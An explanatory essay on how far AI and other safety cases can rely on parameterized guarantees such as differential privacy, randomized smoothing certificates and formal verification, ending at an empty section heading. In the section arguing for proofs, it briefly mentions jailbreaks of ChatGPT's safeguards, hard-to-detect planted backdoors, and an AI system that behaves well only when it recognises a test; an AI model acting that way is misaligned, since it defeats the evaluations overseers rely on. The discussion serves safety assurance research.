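# How Much Weight a Safety Case Can Put on Parameterized Mathematical Guarantees

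## Safety cases and three kinds of guarantee with adjustable parameters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and other systems, and in the last few years the companies that build the most capable AI models have started to write them too. Most of the evidence is empirical, such as test results, incident records and the judgment of people who know the system. Occasionally a safety case also includes a mathematical theorem about what the system can and cannot do, which looks like much stronger evidence.

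Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a computation's output. A robustness certificate gives a distance within which no change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. Formal verification can prove that a program or a neural network has some property for every input in a specified region. These are called parameterized guarantees because someone must choose a number or range to make each one specific. The guarantee still holds when that choice is too loose to protect anyone. How much weight a safety case can put on it therefore depends on how the chosen number or range relates to actual harm, which no proof establishes.

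### What goes into a safety case

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A good safety case for flying a drone over an empty test range therefore doesn't show that it is safe to fly the drone over a town.

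*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object, such as that a certain model cannot carry out a certain harmful task. Evidence is whatever establishes the relevant facts. The paper groups it into seven families, one of which is formal methods (proofs about a system). The argument is the rule for getting from the evidence to the claim.

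The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework for AI systems in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A developer leaves the same gap by writing "trained with differential privacy at ε = 8" directly beneath the claim "this model does not endanger anyone's privacy". Both statements may be true, but the safety case still needs an argument connecting them.

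Safety cases come from the British nuclear industry, where, according to Feakins and colleagues, they became formal in 1965. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended them for the North Sea, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Older regulation mostly prescribed what engineers should build and which tests they should run. Under a safety case regime, developers choose the evidence and must justify their choice, so whoever chose a parameter has to defend it. In ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence asks for evidence that the requirements are valid and correspond to the system as built, not only that they were met. It expects the case to begin at the concept stage and grow with the project.

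Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, became a serious research topic in 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them part of its agenda. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one when a model reaches a critical capability level, a threshold at which a model without safeguards could increase the risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. The company must add the safety case to its assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and an internal governance body must find that risk acceptable before the company gives outsiders access to the model. Google expects largely empirical evidence: automated evaluations, red teaming (attacks by the company's own testers) and threat modelling.

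OpenAI would start earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

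Safety engineers have doubts about how the AI field uses safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that in these cases developers mostly argue, once the model exists, that testers found nothing wrong with it, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development. A theorem is appealing given these doubts, because a proof covers every attack or input within its terms, including those nobody has thought of, while a better test might find a leak that earlier tests missed. With differential privacy, the proof also depends on choices that engineers make before training starts, which is closer to what the safety engineers are asking for.

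### Differential privacy

The oldest working example is randomized response, a 1965 survey method for sensitive questions that predates the definition by four decades. Each respondent flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes then says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. A recorded yes is only three times as likely from the first person as from the second, so anyone who gave it can attribute it to the coin. The surveyor can still estimate the share p of the population whose true answer is yes, because the expected share of recorded yeses is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% of recorded answers are yes, for example, this suggests a true share of 30%.

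Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, turns that factor of three into a general definition. A randomized computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) uses this form. Neighbouring datasets differ only in one person's data, or in one unit of whatever else the guarantee protects. The limit applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. For the coin-flipping survey, δ is zero and e^ε is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

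The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Because ε appears in an exponent, modest increases in it can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose that, if a woman's record is absent from a hospital's data, there is a 1% chance that an insurer will read the hospital's published statistics and raise her premium. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, adding her record can raise that chance to about 1.1% at most. The maximum is 2.7% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The theorem still holds at ε = 8, but it rules out little about this outcome. These figures are upper bounds, and the actual chance may be far lower.

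The small additive term δ (delta) allows for failure, and the failure can be drastic. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), the draft of guidance that the US standards agency NIST finalised in March 2025, gives the example of a procedure that picks one person at random out of n and publishes that person's record in full. This procedure satisfies the definition as long as δ is greater than 1/n, so practitioners set δ far below 1/n. δ also trades off against ε. Several variants of differential privacy have parameters of their own, which analysts convert into ε and δ for comparison. Near and Darais show one such guarantee that converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The protection is the same in both cases, so an ε can't be interpreted without its δ.

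The privacy unit is the amount of data by which two "neighbouring" datasets differ: a person, a household, a day of use, one record or one sequence of text. Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important than ε. Their example is a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to the same customer. If the unit is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether the customer bought one latte more or fewer, but not whether the total was under 30 or over 200, because those totals are many sales apart. ε adds up over the sales by which two datasets differ, so ε = 0.1 per sale becomes ε = 61 for a customer with 610 sales. If the unit is the customer, ε = 0.1 covers all of that customer's purchases together. A taxi company that protects single trips likewise gives weaker protection to a passenger who takes a taxi home every night.

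The protection usually comes from added noise. The engineer works out the sensitivity of a query, which is the most that one unit can change the result, and scales the noise to the sensitivity divided by ε. If the unit is a single sale, a count of sales has a sensitivity of 1. With the Laplace mechanism, a standard method that draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, the published count lands within 3 of the truth 95% of the time at ε = 1, and within 30 at ε = 0.1. To protect customers, the stand has to cap the number of sales it counts from each one. A cap of 30 multiplies the sensitivity and the noise by 30, so at ε = 1 the noise stays within 90 sales 95% of the time. The cap also leaves out 580 of the regular's purchases.

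Two properties make the definition useful beyond a single count. Privacy losses add up under composition, so ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1, even if the analyst designs each one after seeing the results of the last. This is why people speak of a privacy budget. The guarantee also survives post-processing, meaning that no one can weaken it by working on the output without going back to the private data. The ceiling therefore applies to the insurer in the example, even though the insurer takes no part in the computation. Cyffers points out that older methods lack such properties. For example, k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, can fail outright when someone applies it twice to the same dataset.

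Training a neural network privately combines all of this. At each step, the engineers limit how much any one example can change the model's parameters and add noise to the combined update. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the privacy budget over the whole run. Using the finished model only post-processes the results of those noisy steps, so one ε covers everything the model will ever output, at least with respect to the training data. But ε is a property of the training procedure, and nobody can determine it from the model alone, because a run with ε = 1 and a run with no privacy protection could produce identical models.

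The noise reduces accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary models reach about 90% accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, while a fully private one reaches 39.2% at ε = 8.

### Randomized smoothing

Changing an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can change an image classifier's answer. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Defences against one attack tend to fail against the next, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace this cycle through a decade of papers. Certificates are an attempt to break the cycle by proving that no attack within a certain size can work, whatever its method.

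Randomized smoothing is the most widely applicable way to obtain a robustness certificate, because it works with almost any classifier. The engineer makes N copies of an image x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The certificate applies only to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

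Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and p_B an upper bound on the same probability for the runner-up. The certified radius is the distance from x within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably does not change:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

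This works because an attacker who moves the image by a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the votes cannot change much. Measured on the scale of standard deviations, the winner's vote share can fall by at most d/σ and the runner-up's can rise by at most d/σ. In that worst case, they meet when 2d/σ equals the original gap between them, and solving for d gives the formula.

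For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the gap is 2.33 − (−2.33), or about 4.65, and r is a quarter of that, about 1.16.

The figure 1.16 is a straight-line distance in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over them can change each by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Concentrating the whole distance on one pixel would not turn it from pure black to pure white, since that takes √3, or about 1.73. Whether 1.16 is a large distance depends on what the classifier is for.

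The radius also depends on σ and on how p_A and p_B are estimated. A larger σ increases r directly, but it also adds noise to the image, which lowers p_A. The engineer can only estimate p_A and p_B from N noisy copies at some confidence level, and this alone can limit the radius. If all 100 copies get the same label, a 99.9% confidence level justifies only p_A ≥ 0.933, and with σ = 0.5 (and p_B at most the remainder) the radius is 0.75. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is 1.91. The classifier and the image are the same, so the increase comes entirely from the extra computation. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate still has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, so a company that certifies ten thousand images should expect up to ten wrong certificates on average.

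A certificate concerns whether the answer changes, not whether it was right to begin with. Cullen and colleagues stress that a misclassified image, or one an attacker has already altered, can also have a certificate.

### Verified input regions

A verified input region is a set of inputs for which someone has proved a stated property of a program or network. The property might be that a controller never commands more than a certain torque, or that a classifier assigns the same label throughout a neighbourhood of one input. The classifier proof is also a robustness certificate, but it uses no sampling and has no confidence level.

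The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward. One neuron is enough to see it. Let a neuron compute ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, and let a lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and b anywhere in [0.1, 0.3]. Then:

- 2a lies in [0.8, 1.2]
- −b lies in [−0.3, −0.1]
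- their sum lies in [0.5, 1.1]
- ReLU changes nothing, since the whole range is positive, so the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]

These few lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs. If the requirement was that the output stay below 1.2, they prove that it is met. The parameters are the four endpoints of the input ranges, and the proof holds only for inputs within those ranges. If a and b range over [0, 1] instead, the output can be anything from 0 to 2, which breaks the requirement.

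For one neuron the interval is exact, because 0.5 and 1.1 both occur. With more neurons, the computed interval can be wider than the true range. Suppose the next layer takes two copies of this neuron and subtracts one from the other, so the true answer is always zero. Interval propagation doesn't track the fact that the two are copies, so it subtracts [0.5, 1.1] from [0.5, 1.1] and returns [−0.6, 0.6]. If the requirement is that the difference stay below 0.1, the network meets it, but the method cannot prove that it does. Convex relaxation, a related technique, keeps track of linear relations between neurons and typically gets tighter bounds, though Cullen and colleagues describe both methods as infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data because of the time and memory they need.

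Exact verifiers do not exaggerate. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero, and once the pattern of on and off is fixed the whole network is an ordinary linear function that a solver can check precisely. The verifier works through the possible patterns and ends with either a proof or a concrete input that violates the property. A bounding method ends with either a proof or a shrug. Neither, if its code is correct, ever issues a false proof. The price of exactness is that n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and although good solvers discard most of them early, in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. (The vocabulary is a trap. Cullen and colleagues call a method exact whenever its bounds hold with certainty as opposed to high probability, so for them interval propagation is exact.)

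### From theorem to safety claim

Suppose that a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its patients' scans, with differential privacy at the level of the patient and ε = 3, and wants to release it. Its safety case contains the claim that the release will not cause patients unacceptable harm, and the theorem is part of the evidence. To get from one to the other the hospital needs four premises:

1. The running system satisfies the theorem.
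2. The bound, at the chosen value of the parameter, means tolerable harm.
3. The threat model, which is the set of attackers, inputs or events against which the guarantee holds, covers what will happen in use.
4. Other evidence covers the harms that remain.

The disputes over parameterized guarantees are about these premises, not the mathematics. Cyffers thinks critics blame ε for a difficulty that lies in privacy risk itself and that any rigorous method would face. Cullen and colleagues think current robustness certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. The two papers address different guarantees and reach very different verdicts, but neither finds an error in a proof.

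The claim that the running system satisfies the theorem is a factual claim about software. The proof of differential privacy assumes real numbers and perfect randomness, but the hospital runs code on a machine that has neither. Near and Darais compare implementing these algorithms to implementing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and advise against writing one's own. With smoothing, the deployed system may simply omit the certified procedure. A certificate that needed 100,000 runs of the network per image takes a lot of computation, and if the product team ships the original network with a single run per image, the certificate does not apply to the deployed system.

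No general rule converts a bound into an amount of harm, so a safety case has to show separately that the harm is tolerable. Cyffers illustrates this with randomized response. For a yes-or-no question, respondents report the truth 75% of the time at ε = ln 3. If the question is which of 3,790 emoji someone likes best, they report the truth less than 0.1% of the time at the same ε, and getting back to 75% takes an ε of about 9.3, which most people in the field would call very high. The same ε can therefore mean quite different odds of exposure, so the hospital cannot defend its ε of 3 by noting that someone else used 3. It would have to say what a patient stands to lose and how likely that loss becomes. A radius of 1.16 or an interval of [0.4, 0.6] needs the same kind of justification.

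The threat model also limits each guarantee. An attacker who rotates an image by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, and the total distance goes far beyond any radius of this size even though a person sees the same picture. An input of b = 0.35 falls outside the verified region of the single neuron, so the proof does not cover it. For limits of this kind, safety engineers following ASEMS ask how users will learn of the limitation and how anyone will enforce compliance with it. For the neuron, a check could reject inputs outside the box. It is less clear what the check would be for a picture that a stranger has tampered with. The hospital's guarantee holds against anyone who studies the released model, however clever, but not against a thief who copies the scans from the hospital's server. Near and Darais note that such a breach nullifies the protection completely.

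Some harms fall outside the guarantee even when everything works. Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about a patient from what is true of patients in general. If the model shows that a certain scan pattern is associated with early dementia, people can apply that finding to anyone with the pattern, including those who never visited the hospital. Differential privacy also does not ensure that the diagnoses are correct. To address these harms, the safety case needs other evidence, such as clinical trials and monitoring, and some method for combining such different kinds of evidence.

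Changing the parameter affects some premises more than others. Lowering ε from 3 to 1 strengthens the hospital's argument that the permitted harm is tolerable, but it doesn't address a bug in the noise generator or data theft from the server. It may also make the remaining harms worse, because it adds noise to training, and a noisier model misses more tumours.

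## The case for making a proof the main evidence of safety

Some researchers want a proof to be the main evidence in a safety case, even though it needs all this support, because a clean test result establishes so little. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Testing can show that a system is unsafe, but testers who fail to break it know only that the attacks tried so far don't work, and the next attacker may be more skilled. Someone could even have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

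Testing can also produce a numerical estimate of risk. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But that inference assumes that driving conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. Testing is even less reliable for an AI system that can tell a test from real use, because the system could behave well only in the test.

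A proof doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular patient's scan was in a model's training data. As Cyffers explains, differential privacy limits every possible way of guessing. The share of training patients whom the attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of other patients whom the attacker mistakes for training patients, plus δ. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who mistakes 5% of the other patients for training patients can correctly identify at most 13.6% of the training patients.

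### Ending the cycle of attack and defence

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence of proofs for image classifiers in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is a family of distance measures that includes straight-line distance). They accept that real attackers aren't limited to tiny changes in pixels, but argue that resistance to such changes is a minimum requirement for using a classifier where security matters. If a change that no person can see switches a classifier's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon", the classifier is relying on something unrelated to pandas.

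They also doubt that anyone can certify the broader property people want, which is that the answer stays the same whenever the picture means the same thing. Nobody has a formal definition of "means the same thing". An engineer could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. The method does fit some realistic changes, such as rotations, for which an engineer can certify a range of angles instead of a pixel distance.

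Before deployment, a certificate can give a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy under attack. Testing against a fixed set of attacks gives only an upper limit, since a better attack may lower the score. Mangal and colleagues use verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at the chosen radius. They prove that accuracy under any attack within that radius is at least this high, on average over the kind of images that the test set represents. If 6,000 of 10,000 test images pass, an engineer who allows for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality can be 99.9% confident that no such attack pushes accuracy below about 58%.

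The theorem assumes that images with different true labels lie at least two radii apart, and that the true label never changes within the radius. Both assumptions are reasonable for small radii, and Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets have this separation. They fail for large radii, because changing enough pixels turns a handwritten 3 into an 8.

In operation, the classifier can check each image as it arrives and refuse to answer when it can't certify the result. If the attacker stayed within the radius, any answer it gives is the one it would have given for the original image. Attackers can still force it to refuse. The check also has to be fast, which rules out most methods. Exact verification, for example, can take five minutes per image even on a small network.

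Mangal and colleagues therefore favour training networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit K on how fast the output can change as the input moves. If the winning label leads by a margin m, and that lead can shrink by at most K per unit of distance, the label stays the same for any input less than m/K away. With m = 2 and K = 4, the certified radius is 0.5, and the check takes one division.

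They report rapid progress with such networks, but the radius in their benchmark comparison is 36/255, or about 0.14. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, each value changes by about two-thirds of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Failing such a test would count seriously against a classifier in a security role, but passing it rules out only one kind of attack, and most of the safety case would still have to be made. Mangal and colleagues themselves say that the practical impact of this research is unclear and that few companies use certified defences.

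### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, which a certificate for one image can't give. They compare today's AI to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

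- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Some applications need little of this machinery. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, for which the specification could be a list of forbidden sequences. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is far harder, because someone would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to check). Testing, however automated, stays in the lower levels. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above,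 where the verifier can at least quantify how much it has left unchecked.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can model the world accurately enough by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. This lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, so a guarantee over a long period needs an extremely accurate model.

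They also reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is probably the best argument for the whole view, because a reviewer can challenge a written assumption, while the assumptions behind a set of tests may never be stated. But a written assumption can still be false. Most of the evidence for the figure of one in a thousand will come from observations and experiments, so relying on the proof shifts much of the testing from the AI system to the model of its surroundings.

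The main public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has since changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected. Specialised models for the programme no longer seemed worth funding, so the agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof.

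By May 2026, the new director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, states that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

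The programme still produces proofs, but its first targets are now software and hardware, where the case for proof is much stronger. ARIA (2026) promises, in its call for cybersecurity projects, "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification", which eliminates entire classes of attack. An earlier US military research programme provides a good precedent. Ammann notes that its formally verified components held up when testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

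AI is also making such proofs much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. These guarantees are parameterized too, covering 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits the programs won't crash, though they could still compute the wrong answer.

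None of these proofs is about how Claude itself behaves. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, makes the same distinction. It describes formal verification as promising for code that AI writes and for the software that contains an AI system, and as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions". But it concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the need to choose their assumptions well. Ammann expects that, as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

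### Why ε is hard to choose

In differential privacy, the most criticized assumption is the value of ε, which critics often say nobody knows how to set. Cyffers answers much as Dalrymple and colleagues do, arguing that the difficulty comes from the risk itself, so every serious method faces it. Whether a disclosure does harm depends on factors such as who receives the information and on what terms, which no single number can capture. For example, people who publish their contact details in a patent may still object when a language model puts those details in a targeted advertisement. Cyffers compares ε to accuracy, which researchers use even though most people couldn't set a sensible minimum for it either.

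A general formula lies behind the earlier comparison of the yes-or-no and emoji surveys. In randomized response with K possible answers, the respondent gives the true one with probability

e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Setting this probability to 3/4 gives e^ε = 3(K − 1), so the ε that goes with a 75% chance of a true answer rises with the number of options, from ln 3 for two to about 9.3 for 3,790 emoji. Cyffers concludes that a moderately large ε can still give meaningful protection when there are many possible outputs.

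That conclusion depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who starts with no idea which emoji a respondent likes best becomes 75% sure after seeing the answer. One who has already narrowed it down to two equally likely emoji will see the true one three times out of four, and will then be 99.99% sure of it. In the yes-or-no survey, an attacker who starts at 50% can never get beyond 75%. So the larger ε reflects a larger risk, but only from a well-informed attacker. The example is better evidence that risk depends on context than that large budgets are safe.

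Cyffers's case against the alternatives is stronger. The traditional approach is to remove names, addresses and other identifying details and publish the rest. Latanya Sweeney showed that 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census could be identified from their ZIP code, birth date and sex alone. When the governor of Massachusetts said that a release of anonymous health records didn't threaten privacy, Sweeney found his record and mailed it to him. Netflix later published film ratings without names, and researchers matched them to public IMDb profiles. They recovered some people's full viewing histories, which could hint at their politics or sexual orientation.

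In both cases, the publisher had to guess which details could identify someone, which depended on what other data was available. With differential privacy, the publisher doesn't have to guess, because the limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. Cyffers complains that people nonetheless expect privacy researchers to break each rival method before they will distrust it. Even a successful attack may not be enough. InstaHide's promoters kept advertising its privacy guarantees after researchers had shown that they could fully reconstruct the data. Cyffers would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to protect privacy without differential privacy.

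A system can use differential privacy and still protect people poorly. Apple advertised an ε of 1 in its first deployment but allowed 16 per person per day, so the total soon exceeded any meaningful limit. And if a company promises to keep people's advertisement clicks private but trains a model to predict them, an accurate model has to reveal what the company promised to hide. Cyffers calls this privacy-washing, whatever the value of ε.

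### A large budget or an infinite one

Companies often find that they can't get useful results with a small ε. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a blog post by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, gives the hypothetical example of a public model that predicts the length of hospital stays and is only useful at ε = 42. More careful accounting might show that the same training process satisfies ε = 21. That is still enormous, but an organisation that rejects such a guarantee rarely keeps the data to itself. It usually falls back on an improvised method such as k-anonymity, and Desfontaines would "rather have a large privacy budget than an infinite one".

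The privacy loss is literally infinite when a method uses no randomness and adding one person's record changes the published table. That table then appears with probability 1 if the record is in the data and 0 if it isn't, and no finite ε allows such a difference. John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the US Census Bureau whom Ted quotes, sees moving from an infinite loss to a bounded one as the first step in modernising the older methods, to be followed by lowering the bound.

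But a finite bound can still guarantee very little. At ε = 21, the theorem allows an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion about a patient to become 99.9% certain. The theorem protects smaller pieces of information better. In Ted's example, a single diagnosis has an ε of 2, so an attacker who is 10% sure of it can become at most 45% sure. The case for using the large budget on a patient's whole record has to rest on something other than the bound.

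Ted offers three practical reasons to prefer differential privacy. Known attacks do surprisingly badly against it even at large ε, although researchers don't fully understand why. If a better attack appears, engineers can lower ε until the guarantee becomes meaningful again, whereas raising k from 20 to 30 won't fix a broken k-anonymity scheme. Organisations also learn skills that make their next deployment safer. These are good reasons, but the first relies on tests against known attacks, the kind of evidence that proofs were supposed to improve on. The other two mostly help with later releases, since nobody can lower the ε of a model that strangers have already downloaded.

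The comparison also depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. Releasing the model at ε = 21 is probably an improvement over publishing k-anonymous records, but it creates a new risk for patients if the hospital would otherwise keep the model on its own computers. Ted accepts that the final choice is a judgment call, that differential privacy can't determine whether a use of data is good, and that a compelling use may justify a weaker guarantee. A census bureau has to publish population figures in some form, so showing that one method is safer than the others does much to justify choosing it. A hospital that could keep its model private has to show that the risk to patients is acceptable, which the failures of k-anonymity don't establish.

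## The case that such guarantees say little about real risk

Sceptics think most parameterized guarantees are too weak to justify releasing a model on their own. A hospital with a valid differential privacy proof at ε = 21, for example, still needs other grounds for releasing its model. Sceptics rarely dispute the mathematics. Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020), in *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, call differential privacy a "neat" definition and mostly criticize how companies and researchers use it. Critics of robustness certificates doubt that the chosen parameters rule out much real harm, and they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will expect more than the theorem provides.

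### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius is only a safe distance from the nearest input that gets a different answer, though researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the image, they say, the different answer may be the correct one.

An extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives one particular label with probability 0.75. Randomized smoothing certifies every image at a radius of about 0.67σ, or 0.34 for σ = 0.5. On a test set with ten equally common labels, this classifier is right 10% of the time.

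Reporting accuracy along with the radius reveals the problem with a constant classifier, which would score only 10% on Mangal and colleagues' verified robust accuracy. But that check needs the true labels, which a company has for its test images but not for images that strangers send in. For those, the certificate helps only if the attacker stayed within the radius. Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a stop sign by a distance of 2, and the classifier then answers "speed limit" with a certified radius of 0.5. The certificate is valid, but the attack still succeeds because the attacker moved the picture further than 0.5.

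A certificate rules out a successful attack from within 0.5, so Cullen and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that it gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image. But the company can't see how much an incoming image has been changed, so it can't use certificates to detect tampering. Certificates may even help attackers, who can skip any change smaller than the radius because they know it will fail. Cullen and colleagues would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

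They also point out that a radius means little without knowing the data. A radius of 2 around an image might include every other image in the dataset or none of them.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

By 2018, researchers had published more than fifty papers on defending classifiers against small changes to an input, many of them citing security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example. Pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Spammers design images from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face scanner.

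The usual example in the literature is a stop sign that an attacker subtly alters to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues note that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works against every classifier. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

Researchers tested a defence for a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken under its own rules, which let attackers change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made larger changes, but only to the background, so that a person could still read the digit. The defence had 0% robustness to this attack. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, typically within about six tries. The defence came from training against attacks and not from a proof, but a proof with the same limit of 0.3 wouldn't have covered these changes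 either.

An attacker may not need to alter an image to get it misclassified. If a classifier misreads 5% of ordinary images, someone who keeps submitting ordinary images will get an error after 20 tries on average. If a defence against small changes raises the error rate to 15%, the average falls to about seven. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed reduced accuracy on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

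Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the total number of errors matters less in security than whether an attacker can find one easily, repeat it and use it against other models. Accuracy on ordinary images is measured with no attacker present and accuracy under attack with one always present, so a developer should estimate how often attacks will happen and choose accordingly.

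Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by c percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by g points. If all errors are equally bad, the defence is worthwhile when attacks make up more than c/(c + g) of all inputs. For a loss of 5 points and a gain of 45, the threshold is 10%. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended model is preferable to an undefended one when attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs. But the calculation works only if attackers stay within the defence's assumed limit, and Gilmer and colleagues dispute that assumption in the rest of the paper.

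Mangal and colleagues treat resistance to tiny changes only as a minimum requirement, so most of this criticism doesn't apply to their position. Goodfellow defends research on small changes as basic science that may help security later. Neither argument gives a company much reason to cite a radius as evidence that its product is secure. Gilmer and colleagues ask security researchers to base their assumptions about attackers on at least one real system. A safety case could meet the same standard by naming an attacker who has to stay within the radius and explaining why.

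### Privacy budgets that allow almost anything

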